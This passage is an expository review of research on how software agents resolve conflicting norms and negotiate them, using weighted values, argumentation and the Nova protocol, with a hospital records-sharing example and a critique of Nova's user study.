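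In their example, a program assigns a university's websites to a slow server or a fast one. The slow server is overloaded and under maintenance, and there is a security threat. Each norm has a *salience*, its importance on a scale from 0 to 1. A norm's support is its salience divided by the number of things the agent needs in order to conclude that the norm applies, which is two for norm 2 and three for the others.

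| Norm | Salience | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the server that isn't under maintenance (the fast one) | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 2. Don't use the fast server | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3. Academics' websites may use the fast server when the slow one is overloaded | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 4. Use neither server during a security threat | 0.8 | 0.27 |

Norms 1 and 3 agree with each other, as do norms 2 and 4, and each agreement has a strength of 1. Both norms in the first pair conflict with both in the second, which makes four conflicts, also of strength 1. A set scores the support for its norms, plus 1 for each agreement within it, plus 1 for each conflict where it contains only one of the two norms:

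- **Norms 1 and 3:** 0.33 + 0.10 + 1 + 4 = 5.43
- **Norms 2 and 4:** 0.30 + 0.27 + 1 + 4 = 5.57

The program compares all 15 possible sets of norms and ranks the set of norms 2 and 4 highest, so it uses neither server. An agent that simply followed the most salient norm would have used the fast server during the security threat.

The margin is narrow, though. If the salience of the permission for academics rose from 0.3 to 0.8, norms 1 and 3 would score 5.60 and the program would use the fast server instead. It is hard to see why the importance of academics' websites should determine how the university responds to a security threat.

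The full method also includes the agent's beliefs and desires. A norm gets more support if the agent is sure that the norm's condition holds, or if following the norm helps the agent get something it wants. The result can therefore adapt to circumstances, unlike a fixed ranking. Sometimes the highest-scoring set still contains conflicting norms. Criado and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent lacks the information to decide and should postpone the decision. But each conflict in the graph joins only two norms, so the method would miss the hospital's three-way conflict between consulting a specialist, sending the history and protecting confidentiality.

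### Choosing norms by the values they serve

A designer can also give the numbers to values instead of norms. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, do this for a regulator who has to choose from a list of proposed norms. The regulator states which norms exclude each other, which are interchangeable and which are special cases of others. The regulator also ranks the values by importance. A program then looks for a set of norms with no conflicts or redundancies that supports the most important values.

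The lowest value is worth 1 point, and every other value is worth one more than all the values below it combined, so three values are worth 4, 2 and 1. A norm scores the points for each value it supports, and a set of norms scores the sum. The more important values usually prevail, but the number of norms also matters. In the three-value example, five norms that each support only the lowest value would outscore one norm that supports only the highest.

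The example is an airport border where society ranks free movement (2 points) above safety (1 point). The candidates are:

- n1: all passengers may cross without doing anything else.
- n2: all passengers must register their passports.
- n3: all passengers must fill in a form.
- n4: local passengers must fill in a form.
- n5: visitors must fill in a form.

Only n1 serves free movement, and the other four serve safety. The program finds two best sets, {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}, with 3 points each. Both are odd, because they let everyone cross freely but still require some passengers to fill in a form. The program allowed these sets because the regulator had listed n1 as incompatible with n2 and n3, but not with n4 or n5.

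The program can also weigh values against the cost of the norms and how much of the original list they represent. With equal weight on cost and representation and none on values, it chooses n1 alone when n1 costs nothing. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues then raise the cost of n1 to 6, to allow for political trouble with neighbouring countries, and the program switches to n2. The new cost rules n1 out because it exceeds the budget of 5, but by their formula, any cost above 2 would have changed the result.

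Later work describes in more detail how a norm serves a value. Serramià Amorós (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value‑Aligned Norm*, defines one function relating actions to values and another relating norms to values, and illustrates the method with the European Value Study, a survey of people's values. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) counts one norm as better aligned with a value than another if it leads to states that are preferable by that value's standard. For the hospital, this would mean working out what happens to patients' files under each specification.

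### How small changes flip the hospital's choice

Suppose that the hospital has done this for the case specification, under which the officer needs only a case, and the consent specification, which also requires the patient's consent. These scores out of 10 are made up for illustration:

| Specification | Privacy | National security | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
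|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | **6.6** |
| Consent | 9 | 4 | **6.5** | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the consent specification wins. If the weight on security rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the case specification wins. The totals are equal when security has a weight of 6/11, or about 0.55. Whether a patient can refuse access therefore depends on whether security gets 50% or 60% of the weight, and few people could say with confidence which is right.

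### Whose weights?

Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the designer to supply the weights, and Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that society has already ranked its values without ties. Neither approach addresses disagreement among stakeholders, which is the hospital's main problem.

Researchers have tried to have agents learn norms and weights from people instead. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, argues that agents must learn norms from instruction and from watching others, because there may be too many to program in advance and they differ between cultures and over time. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) addresses the same problem for values. Learning makes the weights less arbitrary, but agents can copy people's mistakes. If physicians often share files carelessly, an agent that learns from them may give privacy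 little weight.

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, want the whole system to reflect its stakeholders' values. The simplest way is to average their weights, but this rewards stakeholders for exaggerating. Suppose the legal department gives security a weight of 0.2, the hospital administration 0.5 and the government agency 0.9. The average is 0.53, so the consent specification narrowly wins. If the agency instead claims a weight of 1, the average rises to 0.57 and the case specification wins.

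The result also depends on how the hospital combines the stakeholders' judgments. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) present agents that aggregate their users' preferences over values and then choose an action by *multicriteria decision making*, a family of methods for ranking options on several criteria. They tested the agents in simulations based on a survey of users' values and attitudes. The agents gave users a satisfactory social experience and met a standard of fairness taken from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off people.

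A concern for the worst off can lead to a different choice from an average. Consider a third option, the warrant specification, under which a police warrant can take the place of the patient's consent. Suppose that it scores 6 on both privacy and security. With their original weights, the stakeholders would rate the three specifications as follows:

| Stakeholder | Case | Consent | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
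| Legal department | 4.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Hospital administration | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Government agency | 8.4 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| **Average** | 6.2 | **6.3** | 6.0 |
| **Lowest rating** | 4.2 | 4.5 | **6.0** |

The consent specification has the highest average, but the agency would be unhappy with it. Although the warrant specification has the lowest average, no stakeholder rates it below 6. Choosing it for that reason assumes that a 6 from the legal department means the same as a 6 from the agency, which is hard to check.

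In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) note that any single ethical principle can give unintuitive results, and that combining several helps but can create conflicts between them. Their method, PriENE, combines several principles to encourage agents to learn behaviour that benefits others. Using it still requires deciding how much each principle should count.

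Another approach uses more than one set of weights. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) concerns agreements between people with different value systems, and in Nova each negotiator keeps its own value weights.

### Testing a range of weights

A designer who isn't sure of the weights can check which option wins under each plausible set of weights. If the same option always wins, the exact weights don't matter. If the winner changes, the designer can ask the stakeholders about the weights at which it changes.

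Suppose the warrant specification scores 7 on both values instead of 6. Its total is then 7 whatever the weights. It beats the consent specification when the weight on security is above 0.4, and the case specification when that weight is below about 0.67. Stakeholders don't need to agree on whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.6, because the warrant specification has the highest total at both weights.

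With scores of 6, however, the warrant specification doesn't win at any weight, because whenever the case specification's total is below 6, the consent specification's is above 6, and vice versa. The warrant specification is still Pareto-optimal, because neither of the others is at least as good on both values. A weighted sum can miss a balanced compromise, whatever weights the designer tries. The designer therefore needs to test the scores as well as the weights, and it helps to try a different rule, such as choosing the option whose lowest score is highest.

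### Values with no common scale

A more basic objection is that some values can't be measured on the same scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose the hospital's board considers neither the case specification nor the consent specification better than the other. Someone then improves the consent specification slightly, for example by making patients answer requests within a day. If the two were exactly equal before, the consent specification should now be better than the case specification. If the board still thinks neither is better, the two were never equal, and a weighted sum can't represent the board's judgment, because one total is always higher unless the two are exactly equal.

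Defenders of weights can reply that the hospital has to choose anyway. If it adopts the case specification, it acts as if security had a weight of at least 0.55, so it might as well discuss that number openly. This is a good reason to make the tradeoff explicit, but the number follows only if the scores are right and a weighted sum is the correct way to combine them, which the objection denies.

A designer or an agent can also compare options without a common unit. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* notes that judgments about values can form a partial order, in which some options are better than others and some are not comparable. It also suggests minimum levels. An obligation is strongly acceptable to an agent if it reaches the agent's minimum on every value, weakly acceptable if it reaches only some, and strongly unacceptable if it reaches none. The same test works for specifications.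 With a minimum of 5 on both privacy and security, the case and consent specifications are only weakly acceptable, while the warrant specification, with scores of 6, is strongly acceptable. The hospital doesn't need to decide how much privacy a unit of security is worth, but it must agree on the minimums. If it raised both to 8, no specification would be strongly acceptable.

Kasenberg and Scheutz mention two other possibilities for future work. A *lexicographic* ordering compares options on the most important value and uses the others only to break ties. This avoids any exchange rate between values, but if privacy came first, a tiny gain in privacy would justify any loss of security. A *CP-net* records preferences that hold when everything else is equal, and these can depend on the situation. For example, a hospital might prefer disclosure if the patient is unconscious and confidentiality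 if the patient is awake. Such preferences are easier to state than weights, but they can leave some options unranked.

In *value-based argumentation*, which Trevor Bench-Capon developed in 2003, the ranking depends on who is judging. Arguments attack each other, as in the conflict graph, but each argument also promotes a value. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

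The hospital's dispute starts with two arguments that attack each other:

- **A:** the officer should see the file, because this promotes national security.
- **B:** the physician should keep the file confidential, because this promotes privacy.

The agency ranks security above privacy, so B's attack on A fails and the agency accepts A. The legal department accepts B for the same kind of reason. Each audience gets a clear answer without weights. If three arguments form a ring, each attacking the next, and they promote different values, there is still one solution for each audience because its ranking cancels at least one of the attacks. In Oren and colleagues' graph, a ring with no cancelled attacks left the agent with no norms.

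Now suppose that someone adds a third argument:

- **C:** the agency's case concerns a different patient with the same name.

C is a statement of fact, and Bench-Capon lets facts outrank every value. C therefore defeats A for every audience, and the agency and the legal department both accept B without changing how they rank the values. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. Before anyone raised C, A and B were only subjectively acceptable.

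It therefore helps to check the facts before weighing the values. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) uses a model that separates actual conflicts from ones that agents only believe exist, since a vehicle can't observe everything around it. Two drivers who meet at a narrow stretch of road may each think the other won't give way, even though both are willing to. In the hospital, a physician may think a patient has refused consent when nobody has asked the patient. If the patient agrees, the officer can see the file under either specification.

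## How can the affected parties negotiate the norms?

Combining the stakeholders' weights into a single total requires deciding how much each stakeholder counts. Negotiation avoids that decision because each party keeps its own weights, and together they look for norms that all of them can accept. Nova, the framework behind the hospital example, gives software agents a procedure for doing this. Each offer is a set of norms and therefore a complete specification.

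### Taking turns

Nova's agents follow the *stacked alternating offers protocol*. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines it for any number of parties. One party opens with an offer. The next party can accept it, make a counteroffer, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everyone. The parties keep taking turns until all of them have accepted the same offer, one leaves, or time runs out.

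Suppose the legal department proposes the consent specification, and the agency counters with the warrant specification. If the hospital administration and the legal department both accept the warrant specification, the negotiation ends, because a party counts as accepting its own offer.

Since everyone has to agree, no majority can overrule a stakeholder, and the circle of majority votes can't arise. But any party can block an agreement. *MOPaC* (2022) relaxes this rule by letting some parties agree without the rest. That works well for norms that affect only the parties who agree to them. In the hospital, though, the administration and the agency could agree to share files while the legal department still objected.

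Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues also tested a protocol in which every party makes an offer and then everyone votes on all the offers. This gives the parties more information about what the others would accept. But in 600 simulated three-party negotiations under each protocol, the agents did better overall by taking turns. The test may understate how well voting can work, because the agents chose arbitrarily among offers close to their target and didn't use the extra information.

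### When a norm serves a value

To improve an offer, an agent has to know which values each norm serves. Nova's agents get this knowledge from an *ontology*, a formal description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. The agents share a public ontology of roles, propositions and values, and each also has a private one that records the agent's view of how propositions affect values.

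In the private ontology, an agent can judge that a proposition *promotes* a value, as obtaining consent promotes privacy, or that it *demotes* one. The agent can also rank one proposition above another with respect to a value. For example, written consent ranks higher than verbal consent for privacy because it stays on record, but lower for patient safety because it is harder to get in an emergency.

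Aydoğan and colleagues use these judgments to define when a whole norm promotes or demotes a value:

| Type of norm | Promotes the value if its consequent | Demotes the value if its consequent |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment or authorization | promotes the value and ranks above the antecedent | demotes the value and ranks below the antecedent |
| Prohibition | demotes the value and ranks below the antecedent | promotes the value and ranks above the antecedent |

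For example, a commitment to log out after using a shared computer promotes privacy, because logging out promotes privacy and ranks above using a shared computer. A ban on physicians accessing the records of patients they aren't treating demotes patient safety, because access promotes safety and ranks above not treating the patient.

The definitions don't specify how to rank the antecedent "true", which every unconditional norm has. They also don't allow a negated proposition to rank above a plain one, so the accurate version of R2, p(physician, hospital administration, ¬consent, disclose information), doesn't count as promoting privacy, even though that is its whole purpose. A designer could get around this by adding "no consent" to the ontology as a separate proposition.

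### Three ways to revise a norm

An agent makes a counteroffer by revising the norms in the offer it has received. It can change three things:

- **The actor.** The agent replaces the subject or object with another role. If an authorization demotes privacy, a narrower role is better for privacy, so the hospital might replace "government agency" with "government officer".
- **The antecedent or consequent.** If a norm promotes a value, the agent can make the norm stronger, and if it demotes the value, weaker. The agent can also substitute a proposition that it ranks higher for that value, such as written consent for verbal consent.
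- **The type.** If a norm demotes a value, the agent can switch to a type that promotes it, for example by turning an authorization into a prohibition.

The paper's rule for substituting propositions is too simple because it ignores the type of norm. If the hospital ranks "consent" above "case" for privacy, replacing "case" with "consent" in an authorization protects the patient. But the same replacement in a prohibition bans access to files whose owners have consented, and Nova would also rate that as an improvement for privacy.

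### Scoring offers

A revision usually helps one value and harms another. Each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1, and scores a step like this:

score of a step = weights of the values it serves − weights of the values it harms

Suppose the hospital has weights of 0.6 for privacy, 0.3 for patient safety and 0.1 for national security. (The weights and times in this example are made up.) Narrowing access from the whole agency to one officer serves privacy and harms national security, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Patient safety doesn't change, so its weight doesn't count.

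The agent then builds a *norm-value graph*, in which each node is a possible offer and each arrow is a revision that the agent considers an improvement. It starts from the opponent's first offer and applies every revision with a positive score, then does the same to each new offer, leaving out any revision that would create a loop. If the opponent later makes an offer that isn't in the graph, the agent extends the graph to include it.

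An offer's score is the total along the best path to it. Its *depth* is the number of steps on the longest path. The agent usually likes the deepest offers most.

### Conceding over time

A Nova agent starts with one of its deepest offers and moves to shallower ones as the deadline approaches. This follows a general pattern in which each party opens with a proposal that suits it particularly well, then revises it bit by bit. Endriss, in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, calls this the most natural way to think about negotiation.

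The formula for this in the Nova paper is wrong. As printed, it is:

target depth = maximum depth × elapsed time / deadline

This starts at zero and rises, whereas the text describes an agent that starts at the maximum and concedes. The formula that the text implies is:

target depth = maximum depth × (1 − elapsed time / deadline)

The difference matters a great deal. Under the printed formula, the agent's target depth at the start is zero, and the only offer at that depth is the one its opponent has just made. The agent would accept it immediately. (The 2017 comparison of protocols contains a similar slip. Its agents aim for a utility of 1 − √t, where t is supposedly the *remaining* time, but they concede only if t is the elapsed time.)

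Once the agent has a target depth, it takes the highest-scoring offers at that depth. If several are tied, it picks the one most similar to the opponent's last offer, based on a weighted comparison of subject, antecedent, consequent and type. This tie-break is sensible because it doesn't lower the agent's score, and the opponent will probably prefer an offer that resembles its own.

The agent accepts its opponent's offer if that offer scores at least as high as the one the agent was about to make.

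### A worked negotiation

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate Nova with a four-turn exchange between the government agency and the hospital administration, which here puts privacy first. The paper gives no weights or times for it. Access to files affects privacy and national security but not patient safety. If the hospital has the weights above, and the agency has 0.7 for national security, 0.2 for patient safety and 0.1 for privacy, then every step that restricts access scores 0.5 for the hospital, and every step that widens access scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the agency.

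If the norm can name the agency or one officer, apply always or only when there is a security case, and authorize or prohibit access, there are eight possible offers:

| Offer | Hospital: depth and score | Agency: depth and score |
|---|---|---|
| The agency may see files | 0: 0.0 | 5: 3.0 |
| The agency may see files if there is a case | 1: 0.5 | 4: 2.4 |
| One officer may see files | 1: 0.5 | 4: 2.4 |
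| One officer may see files if there is a case | 2: 1.0 | 3: 1.8 |
| One officer may not see files if there is a case | 3: 1.5 | 2: 1.2 |
| One officer may not see files | 4: 2.0 | 1: 0.6 |
| The agency may not see files if there is a case | 4: 2.0 | 1: 0.6 |
| The agency may not see files | 5: 2.5 | 0: 0.0 |

With a deadline of five minutes and the corrected formula, the negotiation goes as follows:

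1. **At the start, the agency asks for open access.** Its offer is a(government agency, hospital administration, true, access patient information).
2. **The hospital replies at once with a total ban.** Its target depth is 5 × (1 − 0/5) = 5, and the only offer at that depth is p(government agency, hospital administration, true, access patient information). Open access scores 0 for the hospital and the ban scores 2.5, so it doesn't accept.
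3. **After one minute, the agency asks for access in security cases.** Its target depth is 5 × (1 − 1/5) = 4. Two offers are tied at 2.4. One has the same subject as the hospital's ban, and the other has the same antecedent. If the subject counts for more in the comparison, the agency chooses a(government agency, hospital administration, case, access patient information).
4. **After three minutes, the hospital limits this to one officer.** Its target depth is 5 × (1 − 3/5) = 2, so it plans to offer a(government officer, hospital administration, case, access patient information), which scores 1.0. The agency's last offer scores only 0.5, so the hospital makes its own.

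The paper's exchange ends there. The agency's target depth has fallen to 2, so its next offer would be a ban on one officer in security cases, which scores 1.2. The hospital's offer scores 1.8, so the agency would accept it under the acceptance rule.

In this example, each step that helps one party hurts the other, but other steps could help both. Suppose someone proposes that the officer may not interrupt a patient's treatment to get a file. If this doesn't reduce security, it scores 0.3 for the hospital and 0.2 for the agency, so both gain. Negotiation helps most when the parties can find steps like this one.

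### What the scores leave out

Each step gets the full weight of a value, regardless of the size of the change. Limiting access to one officer scores the same as turning an authorization into a ban, although a ban protects privacy far more. The hospital can go from open access to a total ban in one step by changing the norm's type, and that step scores 0.5. The hospital still gets 2.5 for the ban because Nova uses the path with the highest total, and the longest path has five steps.

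Scores therefore depend on how finely the designer divides the ontology. If the designer added an investigations unit between the agency and the officer, the hospital could narrow access in two steps instead of one. Its score would then rise from 1.0 to 1.5 for the same final agreement.

Larger specifications also pose a problem because they have many more possible versions. None of the revisions adds or removes a norm, so an agent's counteroffer has as many norms as the offer it received. If each norm has eight versions, an offer with five norms has 8⁵ = 32,768 versions. Aydoğan and colleagues acknowledge that building the whole graph could take a long time.

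Nova also doesn't check offers for conflicts, so the parties could agree to both n2 and n3 even though they conflict. A hospital that negotiates several norms at once would still need one of the detection methods described earlier.

### Negotiating goals and sanctions

Nova's offers contain no sanctions, which Aydoğan and colleagues suggest adding. An earlier protocol includes them and starts from the parties' goals instead of a draft norm. Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008), in *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, designed it for players who want to make their own rules. It has four stages:

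1. The agents state their goals and their *powers*, meaning the goals they are able to achieve.
2. They propose a *social goal*, a set of goals that includes something new for everyone, and accept or reject it.
3. They propose who has to do what, and the sanctions for failing to do it.
4. Each agent accepts the norm publicly by naming one of its own goals that the norm achieves.

The example comes from EverQuest, an online game in which almost 200 players joined forces against a monster that its designers had meant to be unkillable. Three negotiators, a, b and c, discuss how to attack it. They have different ideas, some of them fanciful, and none can carry out its own. An existing norm already obliges a to hit the monster's feet, so they need to agree only on the rest:

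| Negotiator | Wants someone to | Is able to | New obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | show it a picture, scare it | hit its feet, throw stones, shoot it | throw stones |
| b | hit its feet, scare it | throw stones, shoot it, show it a picture | show it a picture |
| c | hit its feet, throw stones | shoot it, show it a picture, scare it | scare it |

Each negotiator takes on a task that somebody else wants done. In return, a gets the picture, b gets the monster scared, and c gets the stones thrown. A negotiator who doesn't do its part might have to leave the group, face a penalty or lose reputation.

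Boella and colleagues also require the norm to be stable, meaning that each agent would rather comply than not if the others comply. An agent may comply with a norm it dislikes because the sanction would be worse. The hospital could apply this test. It might agree to give an officer access to a file on condition that the officer doesn't pass it on, but that condition offers little protection if the agency faces no penalty for breaking it. A clause suspending access after a breach would give the officer a reason to comply.

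Boella and colleagues specify which proposals the agents may make, but not how an agent should choose among them or when it should concede. They do include preferences, by having each agent rank its goals. Their protocol also makes each party's benefit from the norm clearer than Nova's does, because every party has to name a goal that the norm achieves.

### Negotiating by argument

In Nova, the parties exchange offers but no reasons. In *An Implementation of Norm-based Agent Negotiation*, Dijkstra, Prakken and de Vey Mestdagh let the parties argue as well. Their agents represent Dutch police officers who want information from other departments. Privacy law limits what departments can share, and they are often reluctant to share even what the law allows, because a suspect might work out who the informant was.

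An agent that receives a request goes through four steps:

1. If it has a duty to give the information, it accepts.
2. If it has a duty not to, it refuses.
3. If sharing wouldn't harm its own interests, it accepts.
4. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest set of conditions that would make sharing both lawful and harmless. It offers to share on those conditions, or refuses if there are none.

In one example, an officer asks for everything another department knows about someone called Soprano. Sharing would be lawful but could expose an informant. The department's agent therefore offers the information for statistical purposes only, and the officer accepts.

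A refusal can lead to an argument. In a second example, an officer asks another department for information about trade in explosives. The department refuses, and when the officer asks why, it explains that sharing could endanger an investigation. The officer replies that this is a matter of national importance. The department concedes that it may share the information in this case, and does so on condition that the information is not passed on.

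If the hospital's dispute rests on a mistake, such as a mix-up between two patients with the same name, an agent that can argue could point it out, whereas a Nova agent can only make another offer.

The method handles real conflicts between norms less well. An agent can require an argument to be *justified*, meaning that it survives every attack, or only *defensible*, meaning that the dispute is unresolved. Suppose one norm obliges the hospital to hand over a file, another forbids it, and neither has priority. The arguments for and against handing it over are both defensible. An agent that accepts defensible arguments would stop at the first step and hand over the file, because it checks for duties to share before duties to refuse. An agent that insists on justified arguments would find no duty either way and go on to consider its own interests.

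Dijkstra and colleagues had not yet implemented the arguments about refusals, and their reasoning program couldn't search for conditions, so they searched by hand. Their agents also negotiate over a single exchange of information under fixed norms, whereas Nova's agents negotiate over the norms themselves. The parties could combine the two approaches by first arguing about facts and existing law, then trading offers over whatever remains in dispute.

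### Unequal bargaining power

The parties can take equal turns and still have unequal power. Their power depends largely on what happens if they fail to agree, which Nova doesn't specify. The hospital loses little by waiting if the officer has no access without an agreement, but the agency loses little if the law gives it access by default.

Nova's method of conceding also favours a stubborn opponent. Suppose the agency keeps asking for open access and never changes its offer. The hospital's target depth falls throughout the negotiation, and once it rounds to zero, the hospital accepts open access. An extreme opening offer can therefore succeed if the opponent never changes it, although Aydoğan and colleagues expect such an offer to make their agent concede more slowly.

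A simple repair is to give the agent a minimum acceptable score. With a minimum of 1.0, the hospital could still agree to access for one officer in security cases, but it would never agree to open access. It would also need to be able to end the negotiation without a deal. The protocol allows this, but the printed algorithm for a Nova agent only accepts or makes another offer.

The order of turns can also matter, because whoever makes the last proposal has an advantage. In the EverQuest example, agent a first proposes that the group throw stones and scare the monster. If agent b rejects this and proposes to show it a picture too, Boella and colleagues expect the others, who know that nobody can make another proposal, to accept.

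Some parties have *normative power*, which lets them impose new obligations on others without negotiating. Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos study such agents in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*. In their example, a library wants its books back on time but can't fine a student who would rather keep one longer. The system has two *equilibria*, outcomes in which nobody would gain by being the only one to act differently. The student returns the book on time in one and doesn't in the other. The library then obliges a finance department to fine late borrowers. This leaves only the equilibrium in which the student returns the book on time, so nobody has to pay a fine.

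If the government agency could create a legal duty to hand over files, it would have little reason to accept less from the hospital. Even a fair procedure can't make a negotiation balanced if the law favors one party. Boella and colleagues make power explicit, which at least lets the parties see who depends on whom. But they define power as the ability to achieve goals, which doesn't cover every advantage a party can have in bargaining.

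### Hidden and misstated values

Exaggerating its weights doesn't help the agency in the Nova example, although exaggeration does help when a designer averages the stakeholders' weights. If the agency's weight on security rose from 0.7 to 1, each step towards wider access would score 1 instead of 0.6, but the agency would still make and accept the same offers. The agency also can't misreport its weights to the hospital, because the hospital never sees them.

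The agency can still bluff by rejecting terms it would be happy to accept. Keeping values private also makes it harder to find steps that benefit both sides. The hospital may never propose a rule against interrupting treatment if it doesn't know that the agency cares about patient safety.

The parties might reach better agreements if they were more open with each other. Aydoğan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dsouza and others in which people negotiated repeatedly and could ask about each other's private objectives. Disclosing these objectives led to better agreements for the participants. This result led Aydoğan and colleagues to suggest that a Nova agent could reveal which values it puts first and why an offer is unacceptable. But people who expect to meet again have more reason to be honest, so the result may not apply to a single negotiation.

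Boella and colleagues make goals public from the start. An agent that states a goal is bound by it and can't later claim to want the opposite. This keeps the agents consistent but not necessarily honest. In the EverQuest example, agent a could pretend to be unable to throw stones. The task would then fall to b, and a could still get the monster scared without taking on a new obligation. But lying doesn't always help the liar. If agent c denied being able to scare the monster, no proposal could give b anything new, and c would lose the stones along with the rest of the deal.

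### Parties who aren't at the table

The patients whose files are being discussed take no part in the hospital negotiation, and the legal department is also absent from the four-turn exchange. The result lets an officer read a patient's file without the patient's consent. Privacy is protected only by the weight the hospital administration gives it. If the administration gave privacy less weight than security, no step restricting access would score above zero, and the hospital would accept open access immediately.

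The usual answer is to have representatives negotiate for the affected parties. In *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre let agents or their representatives negotiate the goals behind a norm. In their EverQuest example, each negotiator represents all the players with certain powers. A norm negotiated by representatives still needs the agents' acceptance, which protects them against a representative who concedes too much.

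But this protection requires people to know about the norm and respond to it. To save time, Boella and colleagues let a player declare that everyone shares a goal, and anyone who doesn't object counts as agreeing. That is reasonable when thousands of players are online and can press a button marked "Not me!". It would be a poor rule for patients, who may be unconscious or unaware of the negotiation, and for future patients, who can't object at all.

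The hospital could instead give a patients' representative a seat and a vote. Under the stacked protocol, the representative could block any norm that exposed patients' files too readily. But patients disagree about how much privacy they would give up for security, so someone would still have to choose a single set of weights for all of them, which negotiation was supposed to avoid.

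## Did negotiated norms turn out better when people tried it?

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students. Each student played the government agency and negotiated twice with software that played the hospital administration, once against Nova and once against a simpler baseline agent. They had five minutes for each negotiation.

### How the experiment worked

Students built their offers from four drop-down menus: who the norm was about, whether that party "may" or "should not" act, the action, and the condition. The options in the instructions allow 324 different norms. Students also got a ranking of the options. For example, they were to prefer sharing records to accessing them, and to rank the patient's consent last among the conditions.

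The researchers randomly assigned the students to two settings, each with its own minimum for an acceptable agreement:

- **Challenging (seven students):** the agency, or at least one of its officers, can access any patient's data without conditions.
- **Concession (nine students):** one officer can access the data. The agency is willing to present a national security case but can't provide a warrant or the patient's consent.

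The baseline agent started with an offer at the maximum depth and moved one step shallower each turn. If several offers had the same depth, it picked one at random. Nova instead based its concessions on time.

The experiment therefore compared two ways of making concessions. It didn't compare negotiated norms with norms written by a designer or chosen by vote, so it can't show that negotiation is the better method. Aydoğan and colleagues had considered stronger opponents from a competition for negotiating agents, but those agents need a separate utility score for every element of an offer, and Nova doesn't use such scores.

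### The results

Social welfare is the average of the two sides' scores for the agreement, each from 0 to 1. Students rated the agreement from 0 to 10. They also used seven-point scales to rate how collaborative their opponent was and whether its way of negotiating made sense to them. The second of these ratings is the measure of transparency.

| Measure | Challenging: Nova / baseline | Test | Effect size | Concession: Nova / baseline | Test | Effect size |
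|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 0.50 / 0.28 | p = 0.08 | 1.07 | 0.50 / 0.33 | p = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Number of rounds | 8.71 / 11 | p = 0.27 | 0.61 | 8.56 / 9.78 | p = 0.37 | 0.23 |
| User rating | 6.43 / 3.71 | w = 7 | 0.71 | 7.78 / 4.56 | w = 3 | 1.09 |
| Collaboration | 4.50 / 3.21 | w = 6 | 0.83 | 4.78 / 3.33 | w = 5 | 0.82 |
| Transparency | 4.86 / 4.71 | w = 7 | 0.07 | 4.78 / 4.00 | w = 5 | 0.48 |

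Nova has the better average on every measure, but only three of the ten differences are statistically significant at the usual 5% level: the user rating, collaboration and transparency in the concession setting.

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.8 or more is large. The p-value in the challenging setting is about 0.08, which means that if the two agents were equally good, a difference in welfare at least as big as the one observed would occur about 8% of the time.

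The observed differences in welfare were large, but their p-values were above 0.05, so the samples were too small to rule out chance. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.03 to 0.47 in the challenging setting and −0.03 to 0.37 in the concession setting, so the data are compatible with Nova having a large advantage or none.

Aydoğan and colleagues describe these results more confidently in the abstract, where they write that Nova "reaches better agreements (with small p-value and large effect size) faster" than the baseline. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that neither difference in welfare is significant, though a reader of the abstract could easily take "small p-value" to mean significance. The evidence that Nova is faster is weaker still, with p-values of 0.27 and 0.37. The abstract also refers to small p-values and large effects "in particular settings"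 for collaboration and transparency. This is true for collaboration in the concession setting, but the effect on transparency is at most medium.

The significant results are fragile too. The paper calls its test a rank-sum test, which is meant for two separate groups of people. But it compares w with critical values for seven and nine subjects, which fit the *signed-rank* test, the appropriate one when each person rates both agents. A smaller w is stronger evidence, and with nine people it must be 5 or less to be significant. Collaboration and transparency only just meet that limit. The test usually excludes anyone who gives both agents the same score, and with eight people the limit falls to 3, so a single tie would make either result non-significant. None of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for running ten tests.

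### More agreements or better ones?

Three students in each setting reached no agreement with the baseline, which Aydoğan and colleagues give as the reason for its low welfare scores. They don't say how they scored a failed negotiation, but zero seems likely. If so, the agreements that students reached with the baseline averaged 0.28 × 7/4 = 0.49 in the challenging setting and 0.33 × 9/6 = 0.50 in the concession setting. Nova's average was 0.50 in both. Nova therefore reached more agreements than the baseline, but they were no better on average unless some negotiations with Nova also failed, which the paper doesn't mention.

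That would still be useful, since a hospital with no agreed norm may be worse off than one with a mediocre norm. If every negotiation with Nova succeeded, then six students failed with the baseline and none failed with Nova. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so it would be stronger evidence than the welfare scores.

An average welfare of 0.50 is also weak evidence of an agreement's quality. When one side's gain is the other's loss, almost any agreement can score 0.50. In the eight-offer example used to illustrate Nova, dividing each side's score by its maximum gives an average of exactly 0.50 for every offer, from open access to a total ban. The paper doesn't report the two sides' scores separately, so a balanced compromise and a complete victory for the agency could have the same reported average.

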